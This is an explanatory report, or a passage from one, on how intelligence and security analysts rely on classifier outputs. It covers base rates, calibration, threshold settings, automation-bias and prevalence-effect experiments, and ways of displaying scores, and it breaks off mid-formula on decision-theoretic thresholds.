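# Presenting Classifier Outputs to Human Analysts, and How to Prevent Overreliance

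## What a classifier tells an analyst, and how reliance on it goes wrong

Threat assessment means judging, from incomplete evidence, whether a person, object or event could do harm and how soon anyone needs to act. Intelligence officers, security teams at large companies, and police staff who read tips from the public all do this work. Collecting enough information used to be the hard part. But according to Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, drones, satellites, radars, cameras and open sources now yield so much that going through all of it would take millions of analysts.

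One response to that surplus is a classifier, a program that assigns an item, such as an image, message or document, to one of several categories and usually gives each category a score. Analysts who use one start from its output, so their judgement depends partly on a program that is sometimes wrong.

### Where the classifier enters the work

An imagery analyst compares new pictures of a port, a barracks or a stretch of road with older ones, identifies the objects in them and reports what has changed. Before the analyst starts, a classifier processes each picture in small tiles and marks those that probably contain an object such as an aircraft or a missile launcher. The analyst opens the marked tiles first. *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, a trade-press article in The Cipher Brief, lists imagery, signals and open sources among the kinds of intelligence best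 suited to AI, because the data are plentiful and the results measurable.

Security-alert work is similar. Network monitoring software records logins, file transfers and newly started programs, and raises an alert when something matches a known attack pattern or departs from a user's habits. A classifier scores the alerts, and an operator opens them in the order set by the scores. The operator must decide which alerts indicate an intruder or a disloyal employee and which have a harmless cause, such as a colleague working late.

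In document review, the items are reports, intercepted messages or tips. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists the FBI's use of AI to evaluate and prioritise incoming tips, along with image recognition and insider-threat detection, among the tools that agencies had deployed or were developing.

None of these programs assesses a threat. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which new information can settle and whose answers someone can check, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no definite answer. An image classifier can help with the puzzle of whether a picture contains a launcher. It can't determine what the launcher's owner intends to do, which is closer to a mystery, although its output becomes part of the evidence an analyst considers.

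### From an item to a flag

Suppose a tile shows one long vehicle, and the designers of the tool have given it four categories: cargo lorry, missile launcher, mobile crane and bus. The classifier is a mathematical function whose settings its developers adjusted on a large number of pictures that already carried labels. It turns the pixels of the new tile into one raw number per category, and the number is higher where the tile has more in common with the training pictures of that category. A second step converts the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, is

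score of category *i* = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_k))

where z_i is the raw number for category *i* and *k* is the number of categories. With invented raw numbers for the vehicle, the result looks like this:

| Category | Raw number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo lorry | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Missile launcher | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Mobile crane | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Bus | −0.8 | 0.03 |

The most likely result is the category with the highest score, here the lorry. A tool that displays only this result shows the analyst "cargo lorry" and omits the launcher, which came a fairly close second.

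A flag comes from a separate rule. Someone sets a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores above it. In a search for launchers, only the launcher score counts. The system flags this tile if the threshold is 0.30 but not if it is 0.50. The software can therefore be working correctly when it flags a tile whose most likely result is harmless. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags as a threat, and a false negative is a threat that it does not flag.

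A classifier can assign scores only to the categories on its list. The formula makes those scores add up to 1 even for a kind of vehicle that the designers never listed. The lists can also come from much older sources. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that has influenced computer vision since 2009, includes a dataset with 1,000 classes of object. According to Dstl, its classes came from a word database that dates from 1985, which was based on texts mostly from around 1961.

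A score of 0.35 looks like a probability because of the formula that produces it, whether or not it matches how often the classifier is right. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the items it scores at 70% belong to the category. If a calibrated classifier gives 200 tiles a launcher score of 0.35, about 70 of them contain a launcher. Another classifier might rank the tiles very well and still be badly calibrated, with only 20 launchers among the 200 tiles it scores at 0.35.

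*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, by Hughes, Carter and colleagues, describes AI outputs as probabilistic calculations, not certainties. It says the intelligence function that produces an assessment is responsible for evaluating accuracy and error rates. That function can do this only if someone has measured those rates on items similar to the ones being classified.

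### How often a flag is right

The base rate is the share of real threats among all the items the classifier screens. It strongly affects how likely a flagged item is to be a real threat, but it is easy to leave out.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 items, 100 are threats, so the base rate is 1%. The classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
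|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 90% of threats, but only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are right. The other 495 are false alarms. An analyst looking at a flagged item needs the 15% figure, because it gives the chance that the item is a threat.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of threats caught and *f* for the share of harmless items flagged, is

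share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

At a base rate of 10%, the same classifier's flags would be right two times in three, and at 0.1%, less than one time in fifty. If testers tried the classifier on a collection in which half the items were threats, its flags would be right about 95% of the time, and the testers might buy it because of that figure.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The classifier in the table sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 items correctly, or about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would sort 9,900 correctly, or 99%.

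The example also allows a rough check on calibration. If the scores matched the actual frequency of threats in this stream of items, the share of correct flags would be at least as high as the threshold, so a success rate of 15% suggests a threshold of about 0.15 or lower. If every flagged item scores above 0.50 but only 15% of the flags are correct, the scores overstate the danger, often because the training data contained a larger share of threats, and someone needs to adjust them for the base rate.

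### Accepting and rejecting the output

The classifier is right or wrong about an item, and the analyst accepts or rejects its output. That gives four cases.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Classifier wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means accepting the classifier's output when it is wrong, and researchers measure it as the share of the classifier's errors that the analyst accepts. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

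The absence of a flag also counts as an output here. In the screening example, an analyst overrelies on the classifier by reporting a false alarm as a threat, or by passing over one of the ten missed threats because it wasn't flagged. But if nobody has time to open the 9,415 unflagged items, the fault lies more with how the work is arranged than with the analyst.

A person can avoid underreliance entirely by accepting every output, or overreliance by rejecting every output, so a low rate of one error doesn't imply a low rate of the other. Underreliance also does harm, and in extreme cases people abandon the tool. Dstl describes distrusted systems worth millions that sit unused in cupboards.

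Filling in the table requires knowing whether the classifier was right, and outside an experiment people often find this out late or never. Researchers at Dstl had this problem when they tried to measure the effect of AI on intelligence analysis, because they could rarely find out what would have happened if someone had decided differently. They argue that discussing bias is of limited use without some way to establish the correct answer. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying laboratory percentages directly to operations. The warning applies less to classifiers than to forecasts, because someone can often establish eventually what kind of vehicle was in the picture.

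### Automation bias, inattention and deference

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information from other sources. The idea comes from aviation, where computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported on a simulation that involved shutting down an engine. Kathleen Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka then studied the problem together over several years, with NASA's support, and called it automation bias.

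People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. They make an omission error when they miss a problem that the aid did not detect, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it.

Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment from this programme that helps to distinguish the bias from related effects. In a simulated flying task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could err but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

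Across 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid changed how the students watched, which explains the first result. General inattention would have caused misses without the aid too, but students from the same pool detected nearly every event when they had to watch for themselves.

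The experiment also shows why trust should be distinguished from reliance. Trust is what a person feels or believes about a tool, and reliance is what the person does with its output. The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Judged only by a questionnaire about reliability, they would have looked like cautious users. However, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds (the correlations were 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions).

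Reasonable deference to a better judge can look identical to bias from the outside. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it, so the aid helped on balance. A student who always followed the aid would have responded correctly to 88.

Someone who has no gauges and knows only that the aid performs better than she does will do best by following it every time. She will then accept all of its errors, so her overreliance will be total by the definition above, even though her reasoning is sound. The students, by contrast, could have avoided their errors, because the correct information was on the same screen and they knew it was accurate. Likewise, an analyst who accepts a classifier's label for a blurred tile that she cannot read herself is deferring. If she accepts the label when a sharp second picture of the same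 vehicle is one click away, she is more likely showing automation bias.

Skitka then asked whether people who make such errors see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft in which the computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a failure in the other. They chose between the two sources 18 times, and each time they were told the reliability of both as a percentage. On a scale from +1 (always the computer) to −1 (always the gauges), the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. In a similar study with a car's warning system, the average was −0.01.

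Skitka takes this as evidence that people in the flying task acted before checking, rather than giving the computer's advice too much weight. The inference is plausible, but students made these choices on paper, without a joystick or time pressure. The average of zero in the aircraft version also combined some students who consistently favoured the computer with others who consistently favoured the gauges.

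If Skitka is right, much of what is called automation bias is a failure to look, which makes it closer to inattention induced by the machine itself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reaches a similar position. It treats automation bias and complacency, the lax monitoring of a machine that usually works, as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part, and it reports automation bias in experts as well as novices. Bias and inattention probably can't be sharply separated, but comparing aided with unaided performance can at least show how much of the inattention came with the aid.

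Policy writing often merges the terms further. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to overrely on an automated system, which treats biased judgement and the overreliance it causes as the same thing. An analyst can also overrely because of a deadline, a supervisor's rule or a lack of access to a second source, and correcting biased judgement would not address those causes.

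The cockpit findings also apply better to some parts of threat screening than to others. Skitka's aid announced 94% of events correctly, whereas a flag in the screening example is right 15% of the time, and analysts who learn this from experience have good reason to doubt the next flag. The unflagged items are a closer parallel to the cockpit, since the classifier is right about 99.9% of them and an analyst has the least reason to look at them.

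### What analysts learn about such outputs in 2026

American intelligence agencies must train their staff in the standards of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, and distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. A classifier's label fits these standards awkwardly because it is an inference stored in a database field like any recorded fact. McMahon observes that an analyst may not know when an AI tool helped produce the findings behind an assessment. When he read the directive in 2024, it did not explicitly address the role of technology, and he called for an AI literacy programme across the intelligence community.

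*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The article is about systems that write prose, so it applies to classifiers only by analogy.

Ellison's primer *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) is the fullest public proposal for what analysts should learn. Ellison writes that most analysts receive little training in what these outputs represent, though he offers no survey to support this. The primer is for all-source analysts, who combine every kind of intelligence. He thinks they don't need to build or operate AI tools, but should understand enough to question the results as they would any other source. He posted the primer as a preprint without peer review and published a journal version the same year.

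The first of the primer's three principles separates AI-facilitated outputs, which analysts could produce themselves but more slowly, from AI-generated ones, which they could not have produced alone. Classifiers fit both categories. Ellison lists classifying and categorising among the facilitated tasks, but lists supervised machine learning, the method behind most classifiers, among the sources of generated outputs. The practical difference for an analyst is whether she can check the label against the item. She can do that with a photograph of a lorry, but it is much harder with an "insider threat" score that a program computed from thousands of logins.

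Ellison's second principle is that a machine's "prediction" is a statistical estimate based on patterns in data, not on knowledge of causes. The third covers where such estimates fall short and what they depend on: data rich enough to contain the pattern, analysts who know the subject well enough to interpret it, and new data comparable to the old.

Two of the five limitations he lists apply directly to a flag. One is that estimates are more accurate for the average of a group than for any single case. The 15% in the screening example is the rate across all 585 flags, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether the flag on the screen is one of the 90. The other is that a prediction may match a later event by chance, so a match does not prove the method sound.

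In a companion essay, Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, turns this into three sets of questions for the analyst to answer:

- What kinds of question can the tool address, and are they relevant to what the decision-maker needs to know?
- What data did its developers train it on, and how comparable are those data to the present ones?
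- What does the output actually represent, and which limitations apply to it?

These are sensible questions, and the second leads towards the base rate, because a training collection with many more threats is not comparable to the stream an analyst screens. But the primer does not define a threshold, a base rate or calibration, so an analyst could master all three of its principles and still think "catches 90% of threats" means that a flagged item is 90% likely to be a threat.

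## How the classifier's threshold and errors affect the analyst

A classifier's threshold can be changed at any time without retraining the classifier. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares the threshold to a knob. A perimeter alarm with a low threshold goes off for every passing bird, while one with a high threshold may stay silent during a real intrusion.

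### What each setting costs

The middle row of the table is the earlier screening example, with 100 threats among 10,000 items. The rates in the other two rows are also invented. The high threshold catches 60% of the threats and flags 1% of the harmless items, while the low threshold catches 98% and flags 20%.

| Threshold | Threats caught | False negatives | False positives | Flags to open | Share of flags that are right |
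|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 159 | 38% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 2,078 | 5% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both. As the threshold falls, each additional threat caught brings more false alarms. Lowering it from high to middle catches 30 more threats but adds 396 false alarms, or about 13 per threat. Lowering it from middle to low catches eight more threats but adds 1,485 false alarms, or about 186 per threat. If an analyst needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each additional threat adds about 26 minutes of work in the first step and more than six hours in the second.

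Ish and colleagues think the best threshold can be found in advertising by putting a price on each type of error and minimising the total cost, but that this rarely works in intelligence. A wasted advert and a lost sale both have a value in money, whereas a missile warning system's false positives disrupt a base's normal operations and its false negatives lead to deaths. They avoid comparing the two types of error by treating the analyst's time as fixed and calculating how many useful items the analyst can find in that time.

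### How many flags the analyst can open

In RAND's model, *N* items arrive, *U* of them useful, and the analyst has time to open *m*. The classifier flags *F* items, including a share *r* of the useful ones. The analyst opens flagged items in random order and turns to the unflagged items, also at random, only when the flags run out. The expected number of useful items found is then

if m ≤ F: m × rU / F

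if m > F: rU + (m − F) × (1 − r)U / (N − F)

An analyst who opens flagged items first finds useful ones at the rate at which flags are correct. Once the flagged items run out, this drops to the much lower rate among unflagged items.

Ish and colleagues apply the model to a hypothetical imagery analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and can open 100. Without help, she finds one useful image every ten days. She finds three a day with a classifier that flags 62% of the useful images and 2% of the others. She finds only one a day with a classifier that flags 10% of the useful images and 1% of the others, even though this second classifier has higher overall accuracy (99% against 98%).

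In the model, the best threshold under most conditions flags exactly as many items as the analyst can open. Of the three settings in the table, the middle one is best for an analyst who can open 585 items. She finds about 90 threats with it, compared with 62 with the high threshold and 28 with the low one. If she can open only 159 items, the high threshold is best, and she finds about 60 threats with it, compared with 24 with the middle threshold and 7 with the low one. A change in staffing is therefore a reason to reset the threshold, and Ish and colleagues recommend regular retuning.

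In the model, too low a threshold does harm because the analyst is assumed to pick among the flags at random. But many alert queues are sorted by score, and the top 585 items in a sorted queue are the same however many flags follow them. With sorting, surplus flags would do no harm in the model, though they could in practice if the length of the queue changes how carefully people work.

Ish and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that every item takes equally long to open and is either useful or not. In their model, an analyst who opens a useful item also always recognises it, whatever the classifier's output, but experiments with people give good reason to doubt this assumption.

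### Sandia's letter-search experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear security laboratory whose researchers wanted to know how image classifiers would affect nuclear inspectors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five online experiments that used a standard task from vision psychology. Each picture showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and participants decided whether one of them was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters were L-like shapes with off-centre crossbars.

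The researchers, not a classifier, drew blue boxes on the pictures, and they told participants that an algorithm had placed them. This let them set exactly how often the boxes were wrong, and it kept the pictures with wrong boxes from being harder than the rest. It also means that the results are less outdated than their dates suggest. Gastelum (2020) presented results for aids of varying accuracy in a talk, *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, four years before the journal article.

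Thirty-seven people did the task without boxes. They judged 80% of the pictures correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. An earlier account, the 2022 conference paper *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports an unaided accuracy of 79%.

In the error-rate experiment, each participant judged 120 pictures, 72 of which contained a T. The simulated output was correct for 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the pictures, depending on the participant's group. The errors were split equally among three kinds: a box around an L in a picture without a T (a false positive), a T without any box (a false negative), and a box around an L in a picture that contained a T (a combined error). Participants were warned in the instructions that the boxes might not always be accurate, and they never learned whether their answers were right. Matzen (2022),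 in *When Does Seeing Become Believing*, reports 210 participants, while the journal's analysis covers 208.

Overall accuracy rose steadily with the quality of the aid, from 87% with the 50% aid to 97% with the 95% aid. The problems occurred on pictures where the aid's output was wrong. In the table, "caught" means that the participant gave the right answer despite the wrong output.

| Correct outputs | All pictures judged correctly | False positives caught | False negatives caught |
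|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

An aid can help even if it is wrong half the time, because its two kinds of output need different amounts of checking. With the 50% aid, 32 of the 72 pictures with a T had a box in the right place, and participants only had to look inside it. If the box was around an L, they could reject it just as quickly.

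Some of the gain from 80% to 87% probably came from something other than the aid. The error-rate experiment used only workers with the recruitment platform's "master" qualification for reliable work, while the unaided group had no such requirement. When the researchers later gave ordinary workers a 70% aid, average accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% across groups, so at the lower end the boxes hardly helped. Combined errors also inflate the aided groups' accuracy, because someone who carelessly accepts the wrong box still gives the right answer, "target present".

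Participants overlooked fewer Ts with the more accurate aid, even though they caught a smaller share of its errors. The 70% aid left 12 Ts unmarked, and participants overlooked a third of them, about four. The 90% aid left four unmarked, and participants overlooked about half, or two. The higher rate of overreliance is therefore not enough to argue against using a better classifier.

Among participants with the 50% aid, those who overestimated its accuracy judged 67% of the wrongly marked or unmarked pictures correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Matzen and colleagues suggest that the people who overestimated the aid stopped searching once they had dealt with the box. But they may also have overestimated its accuracy because they noticed few of its errors.

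### Why an unmarked object is harder to catch

When the classifier draws a box around an object, the analyst can check the result by comparing that one object with the target. If there is no box, she has to examine every object in the image, and even a thorough search can miss a faint target. To confirm that a satellite image contains no missile launcher, for example, she has to do the full search that the classifier was supposed to spare her.

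Response times support this account. Sandia's error-type experiment analyzed responses from 587 ordinary workers. People who wrongly accepted a false positive answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably didn't look carefully inside the box. For false negatives, right and wrong answers took about equally long, so people who answered wrong seem to have searched for the missed target without finding it.

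The measure of overreliance counts every overlooked T as an accepted error, although people without an aid also overlooked about 26% of the Ts. With the 90% aid the figure was 48%, so only the difference of about 22 points can reasonably count against the aid. Because the aided group had better workers, this is, if anything, an underestimate. Gastelum reports no such harm from a poorly performing aid in an earlier Sandia experiment, where people found 75% of the Ts that the aid had missed, against 74% without an aid. People who keep seeing an aid fail may go on searching for themselves.

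The error-type experiment also varied the mix of errors. With a 90% aid, participants caught 89% of false positives and 44% of false negatives when two thirds of the errors were false positives. When two thirds were false negatives, they caught 50% of false positives and 26% of false negatives. This suggests that visible errors remind people to check, even where there is no box. But the result for false negatives was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only four to eight errors of a given kind.

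One instruction unexpectedly helped participants find Ts that the aid had missed. It said that pictures without a T mattered most and that participants should judge these correctly whatever the aid indicated. With a 70% aid, participants who read it found 51% of the missed Ts, compared with 28% for those asked only to judge all pictures correctly and 30% for those explicitly warned that the aid might miss Ts. A general warning about errors did raise detection of both types of error. The researchers had expected the specific warning to work better, and it is hard to say why it didn't.

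Matzen and colleagues point out that Sandia's participants earned two dollars and had nothing at stake. Professional analysts would presumably check more boxes. It is less clear that motivation would help as much with finding the unmarked Ts, which participants often missed even when they searched.

### How the marks were drawn

In another talk, Gastelum (2020) compared five ways of presenting the same simulated output. Three marked the picture with a box, a coloured mask over the object or a heat map. The other two appeared beside the picture, as a histogram or a line of text naming the quarter of the picture that contained the target.

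Marks on the picture generally improved accuracy and speed more than information beside it. This fits the explanation above, since a sentence about the top left quadrant still leaves that quadrant to search. Averaged over the formats, a correct output raised the share of Ts found from 74% to over 90% and cut response time from 4.3 seconds to under 2.9.

The exception was the combined error, where the mark pointed at an L and the real T was elsewhere. Accuracy there fell to about 68%, below the unaided level. A precise mark draws attention to one place and away from the rest, which helps only if it is the right place. An interface designer can't remove this risk by changing the shape of the mark, but can prevent the analyst from closing an image just by rejecting its box, since the target may still be elsewhere in the image.

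### Reviewers looking for secrets

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested a task that requires reading to check, which takes longer than checking a letter. Sandia employs specialists who decide whether a document contains classified (officially secret) information. They compare the text with a guide that lists what is secret, and a false negative could lead to the release of a weapon secret.

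Fourteen of these reviewers judged 24 excerpts of about ten lines each, 16 secret and eight not. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with an incorrect one, and a quarter with none, which provided the baseline. Reviewers distinguished secret from non-secret text better than baseline when the suggestion was correct and worse when it was wrong. Stites and colleagues report only changes from the baseline because the actual accuracy of such reviewers is sensitive.

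Most worryingly, participants' accuracy was 25% below baseline on secret excerpts that a machine-learning tool had labelled "unclassified". The tool listed key terms and highlighted them in the text, which made the wrong label appear to have support. A rule-based tool that gave the same wrong label without highlighting produced no significant drop. However, the two tools differed in other ways, and with 14 participants, a smaller drop with the rule-based tool could easily have gone unnoticed.

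False positives mainly slow analysts down. When a tool wrongly labelled a harmless excerpt as secret, the reviewers who rejected the label took longer than they did without a suggestion, probably because they read the text closely to make sure.

A follow-up used full documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive version of the guide. Correct suggestions for secret documents doubled accuracy relative to baseline and reduced review time by 42%. Incorrect suggestions changed accuracy by +14%, but the confidence interval, from −85% to +113%, is too wide to show whether they helped or hurt. The study had only seven reviewers, and the correct and incorrect suggestions were for different documents. Reviewers were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one, so a supervisor who rechecks only the decisions reviewers feel unsure about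 would tend to miss these errors.

In January 2026, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reported the same kind of harm in a different task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same face. In every experiment, people's performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong. Here too, participants faced no consequences for their mistakes.

### Why people miss rare targets

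People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, cites experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30–40% when only the frequency of targets was reduced. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target.

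The cause seems to lie mostly in a threshold that the person applies, much like the classifier's. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such yes-or-no decisions, separates how well someone can distinguish targets from other objects (sensitivity, *d′*) from how much evidence the person demands before answering "target" (the criterion, *c*). With *H* for the share of targets reported and *F* for the share of false alarms,

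d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose an analyst finds 90% of targets and raises false alarms for 10% of harmless pictures. Her *d′* is 2.56 and her *c* is 0. If targets become rare and her criterion rises to 0.9 while her sensitivity stays the same, she finds only 65% of targets, and her false alarms fall to about 1.5%. She sees as well as before but now requires more evidence. According to Caruso and colleagues, a leading model adds a quitting threshold: people also give up the search sooner when they expect to find nothing.

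This affects an analyst with a classifier in two ways. A better classifier makes fewer errors, so its errors also become rare targets. Matzen and colleagues see a similarity between this and their own results. The threshold also determines how rare threats are in each pile the analyst opens. In the screening example, the middle setting leaves ten threats among 9,415 unflagged items, about one in a thousand. An analyst who spot-checks that pile will almost always find nothing and will learn to look briefly.

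The analyst may also miss threats among the flagged items. Flags that are right 15% or 5% of the time fall within the 1% to 30% range that Caruso and colleagues count as low prevalence. Lowering the threshold flags more threats but also more harmless items per threat, so the analyst may dismiss some of the newly flagged threats.

It is uncertain how strong this effect would be in operations, partly because analysts often don't learn whether their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and of blood cells in which the effect appeared only when participants got this feedback after each answer. The feedback analysts do get is probably lopsided, since they discover false alarms on inspection but may never learn of missed threats. In experiments, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report targets more readily, so it is plausible that hearing mostly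 about false alarms makes analysts report them less readily.

Expertise offers little protection against the prevalence effect, as radiologists and airport screeners show patterns similar to those of novices. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, published in October 2025, summarises mammography experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced the effect and inaccurate ones increased the share of cancers that readers missed.

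The effect also has limits. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (January 2026) found no increase in misses when there were fewer hazards in a virtual search for explosives. But every trial contained hazards, so participants always had a reason to keep searching. Sandia's central comparison of aids with different accuracy still needs a direct replication, which none of these newer studies provides.

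### How far to prefer false positives

Gastelum and colleagues conclude from the letter searches that developers should set thresholds lower, accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. People catch false positives more easily, and in nuclear inspection a missed target is the worse error. If a false positive fools one inspector, a colleague may also correct it later, but no later reviewer receives an item that the classifier never flagged. In a search for cooling towers, the same team found that wrong marks hurt novices more than experts, but it gives both groups the same advice.

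They add that they don't want so many false positives that users start to ignore the tool. That qualification is important because Sandia's data can't show how many would be too many. No participant in the error-rate experiment used an aid whose marks were nearly all wrong. Even with the 50% aid, 32 of the 72 boxes (44%) were around a real T. In the screening example, the figure is 15%, and it falls to 5% at the low threshold.

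Matzen and colleagues cite older experiments that suggest what may happen there. In one, participants tracked a moving object while an automated system monitored for faults. They did worse with a system prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. Checking the frequent alarms slowed them down, and they made more mistakes even when an alarm was genuine. With the system that missed faults, they checked the raw data themselves. Other studies found that false alarms reduce people's willingness to act on an alert more than misses do.

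The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the working conditions differed. Sandia's participants had one task, no time limit and boxes that took a second to check, while the trackers had to divide their attention between two tasks. Preferring false positives is therefore sound advice when checks are quick and the analyst has time to do them all. RAND's rule gives a reasonable upper limit on the number of flags rather than a target, because analysts may stop taking flags seriously well before they run out of hours.

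The time it takes to check each false positive can determine whether a threshold is workable. At the middle threshold, the screening example produces 495 false positives. Checking them all would take less than an hour and a half if they were boxes on photographs that took ten seconds each to dismiss, but almost 250 hours if they were insider-threat scores that each required half an hour in an employee's login records. A team without that much time would need a higher threshold or a better classifier.

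## Choosing whether to show one result, a ranked list or a set

The threshold determines which items reach the analyst. The designer must then decide how much of the classifier's output to show for each item.

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a vehicle in a satellite picture a score of 0.55 for truck, 0.35 for missile launcher and 0.10 for decoy (a dummy built to look like a launcher). A display limited to the most likely result shows only "truck", and anyone who later treats that as an established fact won't know that the vehicle had a 35% chance of being a launcher.

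### What each display keeps and hides

| Display | What the analyst sees | What it keeps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely result | Truck | The best single guess | Every alternative, and how close it came |
| Ranked list of two | 1. Truck, 2. Missile launcher | The order of the leading categories | The distance between them, and anything lower down |
| All the scores | Truck 0.55, missile launcher 0.35, decoy 0.10 | The full output | Nothing, though a reader may overlook a small number in a long table |
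| Prediction set | Truck or missile launcher | Every category still plausible at a chosen error rate | Which of them is more likely |

A single result is the quickest to read, which matters to an analyst with several hundred items to get through. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is also the best basis for a decision, because no other label would be right more often. For a task like sorting pictures into an archive, a ranked list or a set is hard to justify.

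Showing a single result works least well when the top scores are close. *The Skincare project* (Sonntag, Nunnari and Profitlich, 2020) describes a tool that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. In its example, a lesion scores 0.51 for benign and 0.49 for malignant, but under common practice the doctor would see only "benign".

A ranked list shows analysts the second most likely label as well as the first. But a list of fixed length includes a second label, such as "launcher", for every vehicle, whether that label scored 0.35 or 0.001. Analysts who keep seeing unlikely second labels would probably learn to skip them.

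Only the full scores let the analyst work out the expected loss from each possible decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rational decision-maker needs only calibrated probabilities, provided she has no relevant information that the classifier lacks. Analysts often do have such information. If an analyst has read a report that a missile unit moved into the area last week, even a well-calibrated probability of 0.35 is too low for her.

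A full set of scores is also harder to use when there are many categories. Sonntag and colleagues point out that most of the scores are then close to zero and hard to interpret. Calibrating the scores also requires a number of labelled examples that grows exponentially with the number of categories, according to Hullman and colleagues.

The skin-lesion tool uses a compromise, a list of variable length. With *n* categories, it shows only those that score above 1/*n*, the score each would get if the classifier had no idea. It then rescales each score *p* to a "confidence":

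confidence = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For the vehicle, the cut is 0.33, so truck and launcher appear and decoy does not. But the launcher's confidence is only 2.5%, which an analyst could easily mistake for its probability. A launcher scored at 0.32 wouldn't appear, because the rule selects categories by how likely they are, regardless of how much it would matter to miss one.

### When a less likely category should decide

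Decision theory has a standard way of bringing in the consequences. Field and Darling (2022), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty*, a report from Sandia, apply it to classifiers. The decision-maker lists the possible actions and the possible true categories, and gives each combination a cost. The expected cost of an action is its cost under each category, multiplied by that category's probability and added up:

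expected cost of action *a* = L(a, 1) × p_1 + L(a, 2) × p_2 + … + L(a, k) × p_k

Here L(a, i) is the loss from taking action *a* when the true category is *i*, and p_i is the probability of that category. The best action minimizes expected loss.

Suppose that missing a launcher carries a loss of 20, a needless check carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry none. If the launcher's probability is *p*, accepting the label "truck" has an expected loss of 20p, and checking has an expected loss of 1 − p. At p = 0.35, these are 7 and 0.65, so the analyst should check even though "truck" is the more likely answer. The two losses are equal at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%, and checking has the lower expected loss at any higher probability.

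In general, with *w* for the cost of a needless check and *m* for the cost of a miss, checking pays when

p > w / (w + m)

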